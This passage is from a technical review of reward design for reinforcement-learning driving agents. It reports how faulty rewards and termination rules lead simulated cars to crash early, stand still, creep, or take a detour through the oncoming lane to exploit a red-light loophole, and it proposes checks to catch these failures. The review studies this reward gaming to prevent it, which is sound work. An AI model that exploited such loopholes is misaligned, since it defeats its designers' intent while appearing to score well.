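| The critic's estimate, uncorrected | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| The critic's estimate minus $U$ | 9,358 | 8,132 |

The reward is at most 10 per step, so a score of 36 means that the pendulum probably fell after about four steps. Kobayashi describes this as a failure of learning and states that the subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged. As shown earlier, the second claim is wrong for an episode that ends with a zero. The learner had found the best policy available, which was to fall over immediately.

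The correction mattered more with the other algorithm, where it raised the score with negative rewards from 61 to 6,020. On four other tasks, with rarer rewards or more complicated movements, the results were mixed, and the corrected estimate sometimes did no better than zero.

Kobayashi also ran the comparison on a physical robot, with three training runs per method. The robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar, had to swing as far as possible with its joints moving together. Every reward was negative, and an episode ended if a motor drew too much current. When everything after the ending counted as zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible, which is the same failure as crashing early. With the uncorrected estimate, it kept overloading them because its reward didn't depend on the current. Only the corrected version learned to swing properly.

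The method's drawback for a car is that it discourages any abrupt ending, including arriving at a destination at full speed. A designer could apply the correction only to crashes, and Kobayashi suggests treating different kinds of ending differently.

### A crash that does not end the drive

A small car that hits a soft wall can often back away and continue. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) argue in *ReBound* that a learner should not treat such a crash as the end of an episode.

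A 1/10-scale racing car learned to drive on a real indoor track, with no person resetting it. The learned policy drives until the car hits something. A conventional controller then takes over and moves the car away from the wall at no more than 1 metre per second. Once the car has gone 30 steps (1.5 seconds) without contact, the learned policy resumes.

The reward at each step is the car's speed divided by 10 metres per second, and a collision subtracts ten times that amount. At the speed limit of 3 metres per second, the car therefore earns 0.3 per step and loses 3 in a collision. With $\gamma = 0.99$, continuing at that speed yields a discounted return of 30. If the learner treats a collision as a termination, the car also loses nearly all of that return, so the total penalty is about 33 instead of 3. Honda and colleagues call the extra amount the hidden collision penalty.

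They derive its size by comparing two returns, one that stops at the collision and one that continues after the recovery. If the collision comes $n$ steps from now and the recovery takes $m$ steps, the expected difference is

$$\gamma^{\,n+m}\,V(\text{state after recovery})$$

The difference grows as $m$ shrinks, because a quicker recovery reduces the true loss from a crash, while the terminal target still assigns the full loss.

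ReBound treats the crash and the recovery as one long step, during which the recovery itself earns nothing:

$$y = R + \gamma^{\,1+m}\,V(\text{state after recovery})$$

The car now loses only the reward it could have earned while recovering. In one simulated test, recovery took 38 steps on average, a loss of about 32% of the value of driving on. Honda and colleagues also tested a target that ignores the recovery time, as if the car were back on the track one step later. This resembles treating the crash as a truncation.

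They compared the three targets in simulation, on a copy of the laboratory track and on scaled-down versions of two racing circuits, with five training runs each. A test ended after 500 steps or at the first collision. The first column below is calculated for the laboratory track at 3 metres per second, and the others give the average return and the share of tests that ended in a collision:

| Treatment of a collision in training | Cost of a crash | Laboratory track | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
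|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 33 | 53 (70%) | 136 (87%) | 162 (73%) |
| Instant recovery | 3 | 11 (100%) | 85 (100%) | 53 (100%) |
| Actual recovery time (ReBound) | 12 | 140 (3%) | 235 (30%) | 221 (33%) |

A car at the speed limit throughout would score 150 on the laboratory track, so ReBound came close to the maximum.

The bottom two rows fit the theory, since a car penalized too little for crashing drives too aggressively. The top row is more surprising, because termination penalizes a crash most heavily, yet these cars crashed far more often than ReBound's. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the critic, since a hidden penalty does little to deter crashes if the critic hasn't learned where it applies. Under the terminal target, the value of a state drops almost to zero just before a collision, and the critic smoothed over this drop instead of learning it. ReBound's target falls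 by only about a third, which is easier to learn.

ReBound also subtracts a running average of the reward from every step, which keeps the critic's values small. Because no episode truly ends, this does not change the best policy, provided the learner also subtracts the average for the recovery steps, as ReBound does. Without this subtraction, the new target scored 47, 131 and 84 on the three tracks, slightly or much worse than termination, depending on the track. Removing the hidden penalty therefore did not help by itself. Honda and colleagues found that the large values made learning unstable.

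Subtracting the average reward did not help by itself either. Combined with termination, it led the car to average only 0.59 metres per second on the simulated laboratory track. Subtracting a constant changes the best policy when crashes end episodes. The paper does not give the average reward, but if it was negative early in training, when the car crashed a lot, subtracting it would have given the car a bonus for each step it survived, which would fit the slow driving.

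The benefit also depended on the learning algorithm. With a second algorithm, SAC, ReBound raised the average return from 7 to 14 on the laboratory track and from 177 to 186 at Moscow, but lowered it from 257 to 187 at Oschersleben. The 257, from ordinary termination, was the highest average of any method on that circuit.

Honda and colleagues also tested whether the critic had learned how much lost time reduces value. They changed the length of the recoveries in recorded data and retrained small critics. With 30 recovery steps, ReBound's critic kept 80% of the value after the crash, near the 74% that discounting implies. With 640 steps it still kept 31%, when the correct figure is about 0.2%. The critic correctly assigned less value when recoveries were longer, but it greatly underestimated the loss from very long ones.

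On the real laboratory track, a loop about 13 metres long with a slippery floor, they trained one car with the termination target and one with ReBound, and tested both from ten starting positions. They also tested a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the car:

| Method | Return when driving resumes after crashes | Average speed | Return up to the first crash | Average speed |
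|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 1.7 | 0.40 m/s | 8.6 | 1.56 m/s |
| Termination | 3.9 | 1.36 m/s | 2.2 | 1.22 m/s |
| ReBound | 68.3 | 2.00 m/s | 73.3 | 2.01 m/s |

ReBound's return improved sharply after about 600 training episodes, and the car later completed laps continuously. Its results still varied a lot between starting positions, with standard deviations of 56 and 61. After more training on a longer course of about 40 metres, it covered an average of 20.5 metres per test, about half a lap, while the conventional controller covered 5.6 metres.

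The gap between the two trained cars is large, but each car comes from a single training run, so some of the gap could be luck. The simulations make it likely that the advantage is real for this algorithm, but they don't show that the hidden penalty alone explains it.

The argument also applies only where the car can recover from a crash. Honda and colleagues assume that it always does, and they count any collision in deployment as a failure. On a public road, a crash usually ends the trip, so a learner is correct to assign zero value to what follows.

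ReBound would need a change before it could help with negative rewards. Since recovery steps have zero reward, a crash would let the car avoid its step penalties. If the ring-road car lost 0.5 per step and took 38 steps to recover, each crash would spare it about 16 in step penalties, far more than its collision penalty of 1. Charging the usual step penalty during recovery would remove this incentive to crash.

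### Rules against standing still

A stall rule ends the episode if the car stops moving, and whether it discourages stopping depends on the sign of the rewards as well. Suppose the example road gains a rule that ends the episode after 20 steps at a standstill, with no penalty:

| What the car does | Survival bonus of 1 | Living penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drives to the goal | 150 | −50 |
| Crashes at step 10 | −10 | −30 |
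| Stands still, without the stall rule | 500 | −500 |
| Stands still, with the stall rule | 20 | −20 |

The rule works well with a survival bonus, but with a living penalty it makes standing still the best option instead of the worst. In the inequality for early crashes, the penalty for ending the episode is now zero. A larger collision penalty would make no difference because the car can end the episode without crashing. To prevent this, stalling itself would need a penalty above 30.

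El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues used an early rule of this kind in *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016). They trained a car in TORCS and ended the episode if its speed fell to 5 km/h after roughly the first 100 steps. The delay gave the car time to accelerate. They worried that without the rule the car might settle in a local optimum, stuck on the track or beside it. They mention a large penalty for leaving the track but none for stalling.

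The study compared four settings: neither rule, the stall rule, a rule against leaving the track, and both. With neither rule, the car needed the fewest episodes to learn to complete ten laps in one go. It needed more with the stall rule, more again with the off-track rule, and the most with both. The study concludes that rules that end episodes slow learning. But episodes without these rules last much longer, and the car could finish a whole lap in its first one. The car without rules therefore got far more practice per episode, so a fair comparison would count steps instead.

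Remonda and colleagues' rule against slow progress is a clearer case of a rule that lets a car end the episode without a penalty. They set a penalty of 1 for leaving the track, driving backwards or reaching the step limit, but none for slow progress. Their reward is the car's speed multiplied by a factor that is positive when the car follows its reference line well, so a car that drives well would earn less by stopping. A car early in training that usually leaves the track before earning enough to offset the penalty would do better to stop. Remonda and colleagues don't report that any car did this.

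More recent rules usually include a penalty. In the CARLA motorway task of *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, standing still and colliding each end the episode with a penalty of 100. Without discounting, equal penalties make sense, because a parked car cannot avoid the loss, and a car that sets off and crashes at least earns reward for the distance it covers.

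Discounting makes the stall and crash penalties unequal, because a later penalty counts for less. The car in that study chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, with a discount factor of 0.99. At the start of an episode, a stall penalty after 10 seconds counts as only −37, while a crash penalty after 2 seconds counts as −82. A policy early in training that would crash that soon therefore gets a higher return by staying parked.

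The threshold is also very low, at 0.02 metres per second. A car creeping at 0.03 metres per second would avoid the penalty and earn a reward of about 1.5 over 50 seconds. Without discounting, a car driving normally would have to cover about 100 metres before crashing to earn more than that. The study's trained cars drove much further, averaging up to 643 metres in the training weather, so creeping could earn more only early in training.

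*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* requires the car to move 3 metres within 500 steps, a rule that applies only at the start of the trip. Breaking this rule, colliding and reaching the time limit of 7,500 steps each bring a penalty of 50. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, the penalty at step 500 counts as −30 at the start, but the one at step 7,500 counts as only −0.03. Once the car has moved 3 metres, it can stop and lose almost nothing except the reward it would have earned by driving.

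One car in that study did wait out the time limit. The researchers had trained it with other vehicles sometimes missing from its view, without warning. In tests where a vehicle ahead was missing from its view, the car either hit that vehicle or waited until time ran out. It was probably cautious mainly because of the danger from vehicles it could not see, but it also had little reason to move because the final penalty counted for almost nothing.

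Stall rules are less common than rules that end an episode at a collision. Only some of the CARLA designs that Delavari and colleagues reviewed include one, and it typically takes effect after 30 to 60 seconds. With ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a car rewarded for standing still has collected 95% of the discounted reward it would get by standing still forever after just 30 seconds. Even a penalty of 100 at that point subtracts only about 5 from the return at the start. A rule that acts so late saves computing time but barely changes which policy is best. A stall rule also needs an exemption for legitimate stops, like the one in Toromanoff and colleagues' rule.

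### What happens to the offender in self-play

When many learning cars share a road, ending one car's episode also affects the others. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes three treatments of a car that hits something: let it carry on, halt it where it is, or remove it. They differ in what the offender can still earn:

| Treatment | What a collision costs when future rewards are positive | Can a collision end step penalties? |
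|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Only the stated penalty, each time | No |
| Halt in place | The stated penalty and all later progress | Only if the penalties stop with the car |
| Remove | The stated penalty and all later reward | Yes |

The study itself let cars continue after they collided or left the road. Each collision or departure from the road subtracted 0.75, and reaching the goal added 1. A car that hit another just before its goal would still gain 0.25, so a collision could be worthwhile if the car had no other way to arrive in time. This can't have happened often after training, since 0.44% of cars collided in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, while 99.81% reached their goals and 0.31% left the road.

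The time limit seems to have caused some of the remaining failures. Every scene lasted 91 steps, or about 9 seconds, and cars with distant goals tried to squeeze past others or through narrow gaps. The researchers link this behavior to higher rates of collisions and off-road driving. The cars' input did not include the time remaining, so they could not rush only in the scenes that required it.

The main danger of letting cars carry on is that repeated penalties teach a new learner to stand still. Letting them carry on also exposes the learner to many useless situations, such as long drives off the road. Removing the car avoids both problems without an explicit penalty, but at first most cars disappear within ten steps. They therefore rarely reach the later parts of a route, and the constant restarts slow the simulator down.

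Halting the offending car is closest to what happens on a real road, but the other cars then have to learn to drive around wrecks, which makes training harder. If each car receives only its own reward, the offending car is also not penalized for the jam behind it. The study explains these trade-offs but gives no measurements comparing the three treatments.

A hidden penalty can also interfere with training cautious and aggressive drivers together. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) gives each car random weights for collisions, comfort and other terms in every episode and feeds these weights to the policy, so one network can drive in many styles. But in any simulator that removes cars after a collision, a car with a collision weight of zero would still be penalized for crashing, because it would lose all its later reward. Even the most aggressive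 style would therefore include some caution that the designer had not chosen.

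## How often published rewards allow these failures, and why few are reported

If a paper states its reward, the conditions that end an episode and the time limit, readers can work out the return for a parked or crashing car. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving research. They collected 19 papers, none later than 2020, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details. They could estimate returns for nine of the ten.

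They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards give a higher return to the car that crashes.

The seven rewards allow far too much risk, since under each of them a car that crashed halfway on every trip would still score higher than one that never set off. They don't encourage a car to crash on purpose, however, because arriving always earns at least twice as much as crashing halfway. Under CARLA's original reward, for example, a 1 km trip returns 501 if the car crashes halfway, 0 if it stays parked and 1,003 if it arrives. Nearly all of the 501 comes from the 500 metres before the crash, so a car that crashed at the first metre would earn almost nothing.

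Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, but calculation shows that including it would not reverse any of the nine comparisons. They did not calculate returns for the other nine papers, though they expected a similar proportion to fail. Their sample is smaller and older than the roughly 100 CARLA papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed in 2025, so the failure rate of seven out of nine is a poor guide to current practice.

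### The cheapest way out

A reward favours crashing at once if the penalty for crashing is smaller than the reward lost by continuing to drive. The appendix by Knox and colleagues gives enough detail to compare the two for four rewards that penalize a stationary car. The first is Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's reward for crossing a roundabout. The second is from *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), whose car chooses manoeuvres such as changing lane and leaves the details to a conventional planner. The third is from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross junctions where it cannot see all the traffic. The fourth is from LeTS-Drive (Cai and colleagues, 2019), which drives through crowds.

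| Reward | Return for standing still | Exit cost | Return for reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | −50 | 1 (leaving the lane) | 1,225 |
| Wang and colleagues | −3,711 | 1 (wrong lane) | 550 |
| Isele and colleagues | −1 | 10 (collision) | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | about 500 (very slow collision) | −31 |

These figures are calculations, and nobody reported a car behaving this way. The calculations assume no discounting, count a timeout as the end of an episode, and use the trip lengths that Knox and colleagues assumed: 125 metres, 1 km, about 20 metres and 40 metres.

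Under the first two rewards, leaving the lane immediately returns about −1, which is much better than standing still but much worse than driving. Chen and colleagues' car earns a positive reward at any speed between 0.1 and 9.9 metres per second, so even early in training it gains by staying on the road if it can keep moving. Leaving the lane immediately would be the better option only for a car that was otherwise stuck.

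Under the other two rewards, a collision loses more than standing still does. For LeTS-Drive, this depends on the time limit. A stationary car loses 0.1 per step, so it would take 5,000 steps, or more than eight minutes, to lose as much as in a very slow collision. Attempts stopped after two minutes, when a stationary car would have lost 120, but the researchers did not treat the timeout as an ending. They excluded those attempts when training the value estimates, so the estimates did not reflect that loss. Successful trips took only about 30 seconds, so a car that could drive would gain nothing by crashing to end the attempt early.

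### A target speed that follows the car

The −3,711 for Wang and colleagues' reward rests on an assumption that their own paper contradicts. About once a second, their car receives a reward with three parts:

- a penalty equal to the gap between its speed and a target speed, in metres per second
- a penalty of at most 1, which shrinks as the car covers more distance
- a clearance reward for keeping away from other vehicles, which comes to 7.5 per second when none is within 20 metres.

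Knox and colleagues hold the target speed at 60 km/h, so a stationary car loses 16.7 per second from the first part of the reward. But Wang and colleagues calculate the target from the car's current speed. If the car chooses to speed up or slow down, the target is set a percentage above or below its current speed, and for every other manoeuvre the target equals the current speed. A car that slows to a stop therefore lowers its target to zero and avoids the penalty, while still receiving the clearance reward.

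For a 1 km trip on an empty road, with a time limit of 360 seconds, the undiscounted returns are:

| What the car does | Target fixed at 60 km/h | Target follows the car |
|---|---|---|
| Drives at 60 km/h and arrives | 550 | 550 |
| Drives at 10 km/h and arrives just in time | −2,210 | 2,790 |
| Stands still until time runs out | −3,711 | 2,290 |

With a target that follows the car, the clearance term acts as a large survival bonus, and standing still earns four times the undiscounted reward of a normal trip. The paper's discount factor of 0.99 narrows the gap, but standing still remains better, at about 630 compared with about 390 for the normal trip.

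Wang and colleagues report that their trained car reached its goal in more than 85% of tests in each of five simulated towns, so it had not learned to park. Their code may have differed from the printed description, under which a stationary car could not raise its target, because any percentage of zero is zero. The paper also lists clearance as a penalty without giving its weight, and the version of the reward used here is the one Knox and colleagues give after corresponding with an author. Starting the training from a policy that imitated human decisions may also have helped. The car may even have driven slowly without the tests showing it, because they counted arrivals and violations but not travel times.

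### How much crashing a reward tolerates

Only the rewards of LeTS-Drive and of Isele and colleagues rank the parked car above the crash. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car would have to arrive before driving scored higher than staying parked. The break-even arrival rate is

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

The break-even rate for LeTS-Drive's reward is 96.2%, or about 25 arrivals per crash. Each trip is only 40 metres long, so that means a collision every 1.02 km. For Isele and colleagues' reward, the break-even rate is 83%, or a collision every 110 metres. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel about 2,000 times as far between collisions as the LeTS-Drive figure.

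Knox and colleagues misprint one number in this calculation. LeTS-Drive's collision penalty is $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. At the assumed 1.35 metres per second, the return for crashing is about −2,342, but both the preprint and the journal article give −515.71, the value at zero speed. The 96.2% figure is consistent only with −2,342, so the error does not affect their conclusion.

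On trips this short, the reward for a crash would have to be about −4.4 million to hold the agent to at most one collision per 2,000 km. With a penalty that large, an agent early in training would earn the most by staying parked, so lenient penalties are not simply carelessness.

### Why so few failures reach print

Knox and colleagues nevertheless saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature. The only learned loophole they cite is a mild one, the rally car that kept to the middle of the track. They suggest that trial and error explains the absence of worse ones. Eight of the teams they wrote to described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used much the same process. The teams wrote down a weighted sum of terms, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. They would have noticed a car that parked or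 circled, and replaced its reward, before writing the paper.

A paper usually presents only the final reward, so readers don't learn what earlier versions did. The documented cases fit this explanation. The ring-road crashes appear in a software project's working notes, and highway-env's old speed reward remains in the code as a comment. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the reward that made their car too conservative in only a few sentences.

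However, nobody has tested the explanation, and blatant failures may simply be uncommon. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, arriving has the highest return of the three outcomes in all nine rewards. The designers may have already discarded the worst rewards, or a progress term and a goal bonus may usually be enough to make arriving the best outcome.

Papers also omit details readers need to find a loophole. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step length. Eight of the ten used reward shaping, but only three of those eight reported the return their cars achieved. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a car crashed because its reward penalized crashing too lightly or because it had learned badly.

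No one seems to have measured how often designers write bad rewards for driving, which would require counting rewards before the bad ones are discarded. The nearest figures come from robot hands. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examines rewards that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, generated for 20 manipulation tasks. With 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's, the robot earned a high reward while failing the task. Another 21.2% and 12.6%, respectively, gave so little guidance that the robot learned almost nothing. These rates may not apply to people writing rewards for cars, but they suggest that useless rewards are more common than exploitable ones.

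### What trial and error does to a reward

Trial and error removes failures that the designer can see, but it may introduce others. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. They then studied the consequences in a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and must spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

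They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, changing only the discount factor, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 hardly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four learning algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

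The score covers the whole of training, so a reward that agents learn from slowly ranks low even if they end up playing well. Rankings of fully trained agents might agree more closely. Still, the result is a reason for caution when copying a reward from one driving project to another. Jaeger and colleagues found Roach's reward similarly sensitive to batch size.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for the game. Of these participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least some layouts. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step, even though each number looks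 reasonable by itself. The car that parks to collect a survival bonus similarly earns a steady reward without doing its task.

The participants' comments help explain such mistakes. Most (83%) judged how good each situation was and assigned numbers accordingly. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all participants also added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn the game without it.

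Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One discarded reward scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, and its replacement scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. But they ran the comparison with their own settings instead of each participant's, so a discarded reward may have been worse in the participant's own setup.

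### Red lights in Tartu

A loophole can also survive trial and error because nobody sees it until the car drives somewhere else. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, published in August 2026, describes a policy that trained for the equivalent of 57 years of driving on a map of Tartu and was then tested in CARLA. CARLA reported only that the policy ran red lights. The researchers had to inspect 110 violations by hand to discover that about 16% of them came from the detour through the oncoming lane described earlier.

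They propose adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red, in either lane. They had not yet tested it, and they could not explain why Gigaflow's cars, trained with what seems to be a very similar traffic-light reward, ran very few red lights. The gap in the reward made the detour possible, but something else, perhaps the training maps or the much smaller network, must have affected whether the car learned it.

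The researchers also watched 117 stop-sign violations. The reward had no term for stopping at these signs, because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs. In 62% of the violations, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24% it gave way but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The missing term was therefore harmless in most cases, so a count of violations alone would have exaggerated the danger.

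The team hopes to put such a policy in a real car in Tartu but considers its collision rate still too high. None of the studies described so far reports a degenerate policy on a full-size road vehicle. The physical machines that showed these failures were small, such as the robot that circled in an apartment and the model racing cars that weaved on straights.

Wang and colleagues tested their policy on a full-size vehicle, on 700 metres of campus road at up to 15 km/h. It overtook a cyclist several times, and nobody had to intervene. The policy had learned in simulation and did not continue learning on the road, so the test could reveal only faults the policy already had. If a policy parks or circles in the simulator, developers also have good reason to discard it before they put it in a real car.

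### Checks to run before training

The simplest check is to write down the whole problem: the reward, the discount factor, the step length, the time limit, every way an episode can end, and whether the learner treats each ending as a termination or a truncation. Knox and colleagues recommend this partly because it may expose a mistake. The list of endings also shows the penalty for ending an episode early.

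A designer can then script some bad drives by hand and compare their returns with that of a normal trip:

| Scripted drive | Likely fault if it scores higher than a normal trip |
|---|---|
| Stands still until the time limit | A survival bonus, open or hidden |
| Crawls and arrives at the last moment | A survival bonus that a goal bonus cannot fix |
| Takes the cheapest exit at once | A living penalty, or a reward that is usually negative |
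| Circles, or shuttles just short of the goal | Progress reward that the car can collect twice |

The script should run in the real simulator with the real reward code, because a formula on paper may leave something out. Simulating six minutes of a parked car would have shown whether Wang and colleagues' reward gives it −3,711 or 2,290. The designer should calculate the returns with and without the discount factor.

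*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used scripts in this way on simulated humanoid robots. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reward that came with the task, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether the training caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the reward itself was faulty.

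A designer can do some checks with arithmetic alone: adding up the reward around a closed path, working out the safe range for any constant, and comparing the reward for a suspicious drive with the reward for a repaired copy.

Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. A progress reward based on the proportion of the route covered scores them equally, but most passengers would rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway. Adding a bonus for reaching the destination gives the second car a higher score.

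Risk has to be checked separately, because the outcome of each of these drives is certain. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives an example in which arriving returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, though few people would ride in a car that crashes one time in ten. The parked car would rank higher only if a crash returned less than −90.

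The designer can also use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, described earlier, to compare the reward's ranking of drives with a person's. In the same paper, 11 practitioners chose between rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty game. When they could see each reward's coefficient, they chose one that trained a good agent 41% more often. Some automated design systems include a similar step. CARD, for example, keeps drives from earlier attempts and, before training on a new reward, checks that it ranks the successes above the failures.

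After these checks, Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error for tuning shaping rewards that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and for cases where watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

Scripted drives can expose only the tricks that somebody thinks to test. A script that drove the car around the stop line in Tartu would have revealed the missing penalty in seconds, but someone would have had to think of that detour first.
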